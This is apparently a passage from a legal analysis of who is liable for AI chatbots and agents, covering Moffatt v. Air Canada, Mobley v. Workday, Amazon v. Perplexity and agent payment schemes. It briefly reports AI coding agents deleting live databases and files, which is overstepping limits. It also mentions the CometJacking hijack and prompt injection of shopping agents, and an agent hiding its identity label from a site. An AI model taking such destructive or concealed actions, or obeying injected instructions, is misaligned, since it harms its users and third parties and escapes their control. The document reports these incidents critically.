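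The main objection to using the framework as a legal standard is that it recommends so many measures. After almost any accident, a lawyer could find one the company had skipped, and the company would look negligent whether or not the measure was worth its cost. IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain and lets companies decide how much they can tolerate. A small business also can't run the cybersecurity and product teams the framework describes.

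Courts are more likely to come to expect a few of these measures than the whole list. Keeping live passwords out of an agent's reach and storing a backup elsewhere cost little, even for a small company. The equivalents for a host are tokens with limited powers and a way to undo deletions. Each of these measures appears in IMDA's advice, Priebe's advice or Replit's and Railway's fixes, so a company would find it hard to justify not having them.

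It is less clear what reasonable care requires of Cursor and Anthropic. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems, so a claimant could ask whether those guardrails worked as described. A claim against Anthropic would be harder because no training can guarantee that a model never chooses a destructive fix. The claimant would need evidence that Claude chose destructive fixes more often than a carefully trained model should.

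Each new incident makes it harder for any of these companies to call the next one unforeseeable. By April 2026, Replit's deletion had been public for nine months. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Reddit users mostly responded that the user should have known better, and a company that sells such an agent, or hosts the data it can delete, has had the same warnings.

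## Court rulings on Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software

A contract between a seller and its customer leaves an injured outsider free to sue either of them. In one North American case, Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a passenger. In another, rejected job applicants are suing Workday, which supplied the screening software, rather than the employers that used it. Neither case arose from the kind of AI agent now on sale, but Blycha and colleagues cite both when discussing who is responsible for an automated system's conduct.

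### Air Canada's false refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

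Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal that handles certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

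Air Canada owed a duty of care because of the ordinary relationship between a business and a consumer. In deciding whether the airline had been careless, Rivers relied on the contradiction between two parts of its website. Air Canada could not explain why a passenger should trust the web page over the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. Rivers did not examine how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, and the airline gave him no information about this.

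The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all of it. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) attributes the phrase "a separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's summary of an argument that Air Canada never explained.

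Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages and C$812.02 in total, with interest and fees. (Rivers made two C$10 slips in his arithmetic. The fares and taxes he lists give damages of C$670.88.)

Although the ruling has had far more influence than a small-claims decision normally would, it does not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on contract terms that it did not submit as evidence, so Rivers did not decide whether a clear term could have protected the airline. He also did not consider whether another company had supplied the chatbot. If one had, Air Canada would still have had to pay Moffatt first and then try to recover the money from that company.

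### A German clinic's chatbot

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany considered similar defences in much more detail. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. When someone asked about the company's two directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", the chatbot replied that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither has that qualification. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, has published the judgment.

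Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that another company had built and trained it, that the training material contained no false claims about the directors, and that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The judges rejected these defences because Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on its answers, and because German competition law also made the company responsible for its contractor. They doubted that customers distrust chatbots, since Aesthetify would probably not have installed one if they did.

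The court's main evidence that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot was that the company fixed it after the association complained. Aesthetify told the chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that blocked the word. The judges concluded that it could have done this before launch. That conclusion is fair here because a cosmetic clinic can predict questions about specialists. It would be less fair for an obscure mistake, because the business would have to know which word to block. The judges left open whether a business is liable when a user's leading question provokes the false answer.

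Aesthetify had to stop making the claims and pay €260 towards the association's costs. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling and Moffatt's case as an early sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website.

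### How Workday came to face claims as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment platform and that all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that federal discrimination laws did not cover it.

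In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims against Workday proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The federal laws at issue define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country had already held that an outside company could be liable if an employer delegated a traditional employer's function to it, such as hiring or firing. In this argument, the agent is Workday, a company that can be sued, rather than its software.

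In one precedent, an outside administrator calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables, which led to higher payments for men. Lin pointed out that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation. She saw nothing in the laws that distinguished delegating a function to a person from delegating it to software.

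However, supplying a tool does not by itself make a company an agent. Lin contrasted software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" with software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. If an employer sets a filter to reject anyone without a driving licence, the employer has made the decision and can be asked to justify it. If the software itself determines which applicants look promising, the employer may not know why it rejected someone, and only the supplier is in a position to find out.

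Lin illustrated the problem with a hypothetical supplier whose tool, unknown to the employers using it, rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the supplier could not be liable as their agent, apparently nobody would be.

Lin found that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and of aiding and abetting, according to Midpage. The surviving claims mostly allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to.

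### What the court has allowed and what nobody has proved

| Date | What Judge Lin decided | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | Workday can face federal claims as the employers' agent | Whether employers really delegated hiring decisions to it |
| 16 May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over can receive notice of the age claim and join it | Whether the tools disadvantaged them, and whether their claims belong together |
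| 6 March 2026 | The federal age law covers applicants as well as employees | The California claims, which the plaintiffs could amend |
| 22 June 2026 | The amended California claims can proceed | Whether Workday broke California law |
| 6 July 2026 | Workday cannot appeal immediately on the age claim | Whether a higher court will agree about applicants |

At each stage, the court decided whether the case could continue. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible claim. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and the parties were still gathering evidence in July 2026, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

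The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) had only one immediate effect, which was to let the plaintiffs notify the other people in the group. The group covers applicants who used Workday's platform from 24 September 2020, so Workday speculated that it could include "hundreds of millions" of people. Once the evidence is in, Workday can ask Judge Lin to break up the group and make each person sue separately. People of Color in Tech (2026) reports that Workday said the decision "relies on allegations, not evidence", which is accurate for this stage of the case.

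The same ruling describes a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Employers can turn it off. Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, and that its system cannot reject an applicant unless the employer takes some part. Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without making it alone.

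If a recruiter at an approval step rejects everyone rated "low" without reading the applications, the software has determined the result, even though a human technically made each decision. If recruiters often overrule the ratings, Workday's defence looks much stronger. The plaintiffs will need evidence of what employers did and how the ratings affected older applicants.

On 1 June 2026, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Some of the most useful evidence may therefore stay private. Employers choosing a hiring agent may not see such evidence either, because a seller that tests through its lawyers may never have to show anyone the results. Law360 also reports that in January a judge questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle the case, saying evidence suggested they had been "asleep at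 the wheel".

The March ruling got more attention than it deserved. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up its effect as "not much, carry on". The court did reject Workday's argument that Congress's failed attempts to add job applicants to the age discrimination law showed that the law did not cover them, according to HR Dive. Federal enforcement has weakened. In April 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department and the federal employment regulator to stop using the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Three weeks later, Lin allowed the private plaintiffs to pursue that theory.

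The June ruling may matter most to other suppliers. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that under California law an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination. Applicants therefore do not have to prove a case against each employer first. The claim can also cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

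### Google's summaries as its own statements

Google trains and runs the AI that writes summaries above its search results, and shows those summaries to the public itself. No separate customer could therefore share the blame when the summaries contained fraud accusations against two related German publishing companies.

In January 2026, Google suggested searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam". People who did so saw a summary that began "Yes" and described subscription traps and invented phone calls. The system had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher.

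LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google on 28 May to stop making most of these claims. German courts had long treated search engines as tools for finding other people's pages, so a search engine had to act only when someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend that protection to the summary because it used its own words and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of its sources. PPC Land (2026) identifies a third reason, which resembles Lin's concern about Workday. The publishers could not sue the websites for statements the websites had never made, so the publishers might have no remedy if Google were not responsible.

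Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court found that a summary which reads as a complete answer gives people little reason to check, and that having to check everything would make the feature much less useful. It also found that people can use the internet well without AI summaries, whereas earlier courts had protected search engines because nobody could find anything without them.

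The decision is only an interim injunction. It carries fines of up to €250,000 for each violation but awards the publishers no damages. German law does not require proof of fault for such an order. The court did not have to decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had warned Google on 2 February and a similar summary was still appearing eight days later. Google said it would appeal (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 12 June 2026).

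In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) compares the decision with rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". This conclusion is too strong while the Munich and Hamm rulings can still be overturned. The Frankfurt court accepted the principle but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

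A rule like Munich's could be expensive. Schneier calculates that if about 10% of summaries contain mistakes, Google produces 16,000 faulty ones every second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction would be far more than people could check by hand. Schneier still supports liability because it would give Google a reason to make harmful mistakes rare. A Canadian musician whom a summary falsely identified as a sex offender has sued in Ontario, and the case may show how much such a mistake can cost.

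### The British position

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its legal statement on AI harms starts from the same premise as Rivers did, that an AI system cannot be legally responsible for its actions. This premise also creates a difficulty for claimants, because the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs requires an employee who has done something wrong in law. Software cannot be that employee, so someone suing in negligence has to show that a person or company was careless.

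The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British consumer law, has simpler guidance for businesses that use AI agents. A business is responsible for how its agent treats consumers, much as it is for its staff, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance does not bind a court, but it means the regulator will contact the homeware shop first if the shop's refund agent misleads shoppers about their rights.

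### From giving answers to taking actions

Moffatt's claim depended on believing a false statement and spending money because of it. The same reasoning would cover a refund agent that wrongly tells a shopper she has 90 days to return a kettle. It would not cover PocketOS, whose database disappeared before anyone could rely on anything the coding agent said. A business like PocketOS would need a claim in contract or ordinary negligence, which have their own difficulties.

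In the Hamm ruling, the judges went further, explaining that under German competition law a company's conduct includes physical and other practical acts as well as statements, and that a company can act through automated software. An agent that signed a consumer up for a paid plan without asking would therefore probably count as the company's own conduct. But this law protects consumers and competitors in commercial dealings, so it would not help a business whose coding agent deleted its files.

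The delivery driver whom the refund agent falsely accused of theft is in much the same position as the Munich publishers, but it is harder to decide whose statement the accusation was. The Munich court held Google responsible because it offered the AI to users and because only Google could influence the algorithms. In the driver's case, the shop deployed the agent, while the provider and the model developer control how it operates. The Hamm ruling suggests that the driver should pursue the shop first. Even if he won an order barring the shop from repeating the accusation, it would not replace his lost wages.

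The argument in Mobley extends most easily to agents' actions, because rejecting an applicant is already an action. A company that sells an agent to screen, interview and reject candidates would find it harder than Workday to claim that its software merely follows the employer's instructions. Sellers of agents usually advertise that their products make decisions, and Judge Lin used statements from Workday's website against it. A developer whose general-purpose model runs inside such an agent has a better defence, because employers delegated hiring to the agent provider, not the developer.

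But this argument relies on wording in the discrimination laws that mentions an employer's agents. No similar wording makes a provider liable for a mistaken refund or a deleted database, so outside employment the argument is only an analogy, which a court may or may not accept.

A company sued for negligence may also say that it could not have foreseen what its agent would do. Blycha and colleagues argue that this defense should rarely succeed, because courts generally consider whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. After the Replit and PocketOS incidents, another deleted database is foreseeable in that sense, but a claimant would still have to prove that the company was careless.

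These rulings are harder to apply to personal agents. Schneier thinks the law should treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it, and asks who will take responsibility when an agent buys something its user did not want. His rule protects Moffatt because the airline deployed the chatbot. But if a consumer's own agent orders the wrong kettle, the rule would hold her to the purchase because she deployed it.

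## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over agents in customers' accounts

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, a start-up known for its AI search engine, to keep Perplexity's agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. The central question is whether a customer can authorise an agent to enter a site whose owner has refused to let it in. Customers have to pay for whatever their agents buy, so they might expect to choose which agent they use and where it shops, but Amazon maintains that the shop's owner also has a say.

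### How Comet shops in a customer's account

Perplexity released its web browser, Comet, in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith described how the agent works in the appeal ruling, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

Suppose a shopper logs in to Amazon and asks the Assistant for a kettle under $60. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Her browser carries them out, Amazon sends a new page, and the cycle repeats. All this happens inside her account, which may hold her card details, addresses and past orders.

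Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short label called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would reveal when the Assistant was active, and Amazon would have used such a label to block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant.

### Amazon's complaint and Perplexity's defence

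Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. On 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter formally demanding that it stop. Amazon complained in the letter that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming any responsibility for keeping them secure.

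Four days later Amazon sued, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon counted the hours its staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet toward that loss.

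PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that the complaint also cited published security research. In one attack, called CometJacking, an outsider hijacks the Assistant to steal data. In a separate test, Comet opened an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious site and asked its user for her bank login. These faults would be alarming in an agent with access to a saved card. But in the evidence before the appeals court, only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks.

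Amazon also objected that Comet makes shopping worse. For example, the Assistant may miss the best price, and it doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Customers who dislike this can stop using the Assistant, so it is a weak reason for Amazon to make that choice for them.

Perplexity answered that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. It argued that any intention behind the Assistant's actions belonged to the user who gave the instruction. Atkins (2026) reported in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity also accused Amazon of stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and to "bombard" users with advertisements.

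### The injunction and the appeal

In March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. She had earlier indicated that the case was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and held that this probably broke the law. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. But the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

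The appeals court threw out the injunction on 4 August. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and Smith reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, so someone else must have accessed Amazon's computers. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but the court did not consider that entering Amazon's computers. Because the law is mainly criminal, courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminal accomplices for using Comet.

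Amazon had a respectable precedent from 2016, when the same court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. Smith distinguished that case mainly because the judges had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether that access was authorised. This is a fairly weak distinction, since Perplexity also continued after a clear refusal. The precedent Perplexity preferred concerned a browser extension that passively collected data, and Smith accepted that the Assistant does more than that.

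Chesney had held that a customer's permission cannot replace the site owner's. The appeals court did not decide that question, because it held that the customer herself was the one entering. It also left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service. So a customer can probably use Comet on Amazon without putting Perplexity in violation of anti-hacking law, but by the court's reasoning, she would be the one breaking any Amazon terms that restrict agents.

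Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including negligence. His ruling is compatible with Judge Lin's decision to let the claims against Workday proceed, because the discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, while liability under the hacking law depends on who entered a computer.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that agents with more autonomy or more direct contact with a site's servers could still break the hacking laws. Meta's Muse may be such an agent. According to Meta (2026), it runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, a computer simulated in software, and keeps working after its user closes the app. If its browser also runs there, Amazon's servers communicate with a machine that Meta supplies, so Meta would lack the main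 fact that helped Perplexity.

### Amazon's move from hacking law to contract

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

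Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that "its own servers contradicted". If the accusation concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, it could undermine the ruling, which depended on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's. No court had ruled on the contract claims when Amazon filed them.

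Amazon had also begun blocking Muse the evening before. In a pop-up, it told users that continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Meta never disclosed that Muse would enter the store, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Both statements can be true, since Meta's system may hold a password that Muse never sees. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

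### Who should decide which agents get in

Amazon says that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. It compares Muse to a food delivery app, which needs a restaurant's cooperation. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to uphold 'narrow injunction' against Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon also compared Comet's visits to trespass when it opposed Perplexity's appeal. The delivery comparison is imperfect because a delivery app builds a business on the restaurant's menu, while Comet places an order for someone who already has an Amazon account.

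Amazon's strongest argument is that agents should identify themselves. Fraud checks often depend on how a customer behaves, and an agent that clicks through pages at unusual speeds can be mistaken for a thief or make a real one harder to detect. If Amazon knows that an agent is using an account, it can ask for extra confirmation before a large order, or suspend every copy of an agent that attackers have learned to control through prompt injection.

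The label is a problem for Perplexity because a site can also use it to block the agent. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and it earns less from a shopper whose agent ignores advertisements. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that, before the appeal ruling, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned that letting platforms block agents could restrict consumers' choices while protecting the platforms' advertising revenue. The appeals court also thought an injunction would impair consumer choice. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position in court, called the ruling right both legally and technically.

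If agents had to identify themselves and sites could refuse any agent for any reason, a large retailer would control who can compete with its own agent. But sites would be unable to manage real risks if agents could hide what they are. Any sensible compromise has to address both whether agents must identify themselves and when sites may refuse them.

### Testing the Delegation Rights proposal

*Delegation Rights* offers such a compromise. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy do what she may already do by hand. She must be able to withdraw that authority, and the agent cannot exceed her permissions. A site would have to admit an agent that meets a certified standard for authorisation, audit records, data use, security and request rates, but could refuse any that fails.

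The economic argument for limiting the site's veto is that the veto can discourage agent providers from investing. In a simplified version of the model, an agent provider can spend $40 adapting its agent to a shop, which creates $100 of value. If the user, the provider and the shop must all agree, and they split the $100 equally, the provider gets about $33 and won't spend the $40. If the shop's consent isn't needed, the user and provider get $50 each and the investment is worthwhile. But the provider may then spend too little on safety, because the shop and other people bear some of the harm. Certification is meant to preserve the incentive to invest while making the provider pay for precautions.

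Comet would have trouble qualifying. Its users authorise it and can stop using it, but a shop cannot give a certified agent special treatment if the agent hides its presence. The screenshots also raise a question about data use, since a page showing a product's price may also show the shopper's name and address. Muse has a better claim, based on Meta's promises that users can choose how much access it gets, disconnect a service at any time and see a complete record of its actions. But that record is for the user, and Amazon would need evidence it could check itself.

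Under the proposal, the provider is liable for actions outside the task, and the account holder is liable when she knowingly overrides a warning. This division would work well if an agent bought a kettle that nobody asked for. It is less helpful when the agent buys the right kind of product but chooses badly.

Much would depend on who grants the certificates. Amazon could fail its rivals' agents if it were the certifier, and a certifier chosen by the providers might pass everyone. A provider can also change its model every few weeks, so a certificate could soon be out of date. Frequent testing would solve this, but Meta could afford it more easily than a start-up, so the rule might protect large agent providers instead of large shops. The paper's simulations use illustrative numbers and cannot show whether the benefits would exceed these costs.

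### A mistaken purchase through Muse

Suppose a shopper asks Muse for a kettle that works on her induction hob. Muse finds a $58 kettle at the homeware shop, but it is aluminium and won't heat on induction.

She has already given Muse permission to use Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. According to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Link wallet for autonomous AI agent payments*, the user grants the agent access to Link, and the agent can then submit a spend request. Muse has a second agent, the Sentinel, that must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed.

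According to Stripe, the shopper is then asked to approve the transaction total in the chat. She sees $58, about what she expected, and agrees. The total doesn't show that the kettle is aluminium, so this approval step protects her much better against a $580 charge than against the wrong product.

If the shop accepts Link, Muse pays with the shopper's saved payment method. Otherwise, Link issues a single-use card number limited to the approved purchase. Either way, Muse never receives the shopper's real card details. A thief who stole the single-use number could do little with it, but a payment for the wrong kettle would still go through normally.

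When the kettle arrives, she has to contact the shop first. The shop sent what Muse ordered, so she depends on its returns policy and may have to pay for postage or restocking. Link says on its help page that she is responsible for her agent's purchases, even when the agent picks a product she didn't intend. It refuses to review such cases and tells customers to contact the company behind the agent. Meta did not promise in its launch announcement to refund customers for Muse's mistakes.

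| What went wrong | Where she might get her money back |
|---|---|
| Muse chose the wrong kettle and she approved the total | The shop's returns policy, or Link's return guarantee if the purchase is eligible |
| The shop charged her twice | The shop, then Link |
| The charge came after she disconnected Muse | The shop, then Link |
| The kettle arrived damaged | The shop, or Link's purchase protection if eligible |
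| A fraudulent charge of $900 appeared | The shop, then Link for at most $500, or a dispute with her card company |

Link's refunds are discretionary, are limited to $500 per transaction and must be requested within 120 days. Link won't review a charge that the customer has already disputed with her bank, so the order in which she approaches them matters. For the $900 charge, it may be better to start with the bank.

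The purchase protections that Meta advertises cover lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. An outside company, XCover, handles questions and complaints about claims, according to Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections*. The return guarantee could help the shopper, but it would apply because she wanted to return a kettle, and no one would decide whether Muse had been at fault.

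Link's help page and Stripe also describe approval differently, without explaining the difference. The help page lists a charge made without the customer's "biometric approval", such as a fingerprint, as grounds for a refund. Stripe says customers approve Muse purchases in the chat. If a child with an unlocked phone approved the purchase, the type of approval the system required could matter a great deal. OpenAI's Dots may follow different rules, but a customer should ask the same questions about them before connecting a card.

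### Contracts made by electronic agents

American law gives the shopper little help if she argues that she never agreed to buy an aluminium kettle. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. A federal law from 2000 also prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person concerned.

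Attribution is therefore the main question. The drafters compared an electronic agent to a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They were thinking of programs that follow preset instructions, but foresaw software that could act autonomously and left courts room to adapt the definition. A shopper who connected Muse, asked for a kettle and approved the price would find it hard to deny that the order was hers.

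To avoid doubt, Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since 20 October 2026, require users who connect an agent to Link to accept that it is an electronic agent under this law and that its transactions bind them. This applies even if the agent works through other agents that users cannot see or control. Stripe generally limits its own liability to $200 or the price of the order, whichever is greater.

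Under the model law, a person who makes an error while dealing with a business's automated system, such as ordering 11 kettles instead of one, can cancel if the system gave her no chance to correct it and she acts promptly and returns the goods. That rule doesn't cover this case, because the error was made by the shopper's own agent and the shop did nothing wrong. She might still be able to get out of the purchase under ordinary contract law if the shop knew or should have known about the mistake, but an order for one ordinary kettle would not make the shop suspicious.

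Card rules have a similar limit. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but the cap does not apply if the person who made the charge had the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority. If a court treated Muse as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's Assistant, it might well find that the shopper used the card herself.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

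Better records would settle some of these disputes. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 as a common way for agents, shops and payment companies to record what a customer approved. Its central idea is the mandate, a digital record signed with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the record.

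In the original design, a shopper who is present signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and price the shop has offered. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs an intent mandate in advance, which sets conditions such as buying a kettle for less than $60 by Friday. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

The card networks have related schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token linked to a particular agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests, so a shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. An agent that signed its requests this way would meet Amazon's demand for identification, but signing would not oblige Amazon to give it access.

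A cart mandate would be good evidence against a shopper who claimed she had never approved the aluminium kettle, and equally good evidence against a shop that sent a different one or raised the price. An intent mandate is weaker because an agent may have written it. Suppose the shopper asked for an induction kettle, but her agent left out "induction" when it drafted the mandate and she signed without noticing. The purchase would meet every condition she signed and still be wrong. Only the original conversation would reveal the error, and the agent provider probably holds it.

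A valid signature shows that someone used the shopper's key, but it cannot prove that she was holding the phone, that she read the list, or that the agent compared products honestly before presenting one. An attacker who steers the agent towards a bad product before she signs will also get a valid mandate.

Blycha and colleagues argue more broadly that current protocols for agents can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. If an employee used a purchasing agent to buy 5,000 kettles for $150,000, the mandate might prove that she approved the purchase but not that the company had allowed her to spend that much.

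### Banks and outside agents

Banks have a stronger reason than Amazon to block outside agents from customers' accounts. If a thief makes an unauthorised electronic transfer and the customer reports it promptly, federal law makes the bank bear most of the loss. If a customer gives her login to an agent and the agent sends money, she and the bank could disagree about whether the transfer was unauthorised. The bank may also struggle to tell her agent from a criminal's program using a stolen password.

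Banks were blocking outside software before AI agents existed. In 2019, new security measures at PNC, an American bank, stopped some customers from linking their accounts to the payment app Venmo through Plaid, a company that retrieved account data using customers' logins. The argument over this was much like the one between Amazon and Perplexity. PNC said it was protecting customers, while critics thought it was hindering a competitor to its own payment service.

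The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in 2024 requiring banks to share data with companies their customers authorise, then reopened the rule in 2025. The rule covered account information, including the details needed to start a payment, but did not give an outside agent the right to log in and operate the account. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't create that right either. Even if an agent's provider has not broken the hacking laws, a bank can block the agent or forbid it in the customer's contract.

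Stripe takes a more selective approach to financial data. Under its terms, an agent run by another company can receive a Link user's data only if that company has registered and accepted Stripe's conditions, and Stripe can withdraw access. This resembles certified delegation, except that Stripe sets the standard and decides who meets it. A user who runs an agent on her own device gets a credential that lets the agent retrieve the data directly. She can choose her agent more freely, but Stripe's responsibility for the data ends once it delivers the credential, so she has less protection if the agent leaks her bank records.

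## Utah's trials of AI prescribing with staged oversight

While Amazon and Stripe set their own conditions for admitting agents, a state office in Utah sets the conditions for AI agents that prescribe medicine, a job the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. Doctronic and Nolla Health run their own agents for patients under agreements with the state. Each company provides the agent and delivers the treatment, so no business customer shares the blame.

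### What the two agents may do

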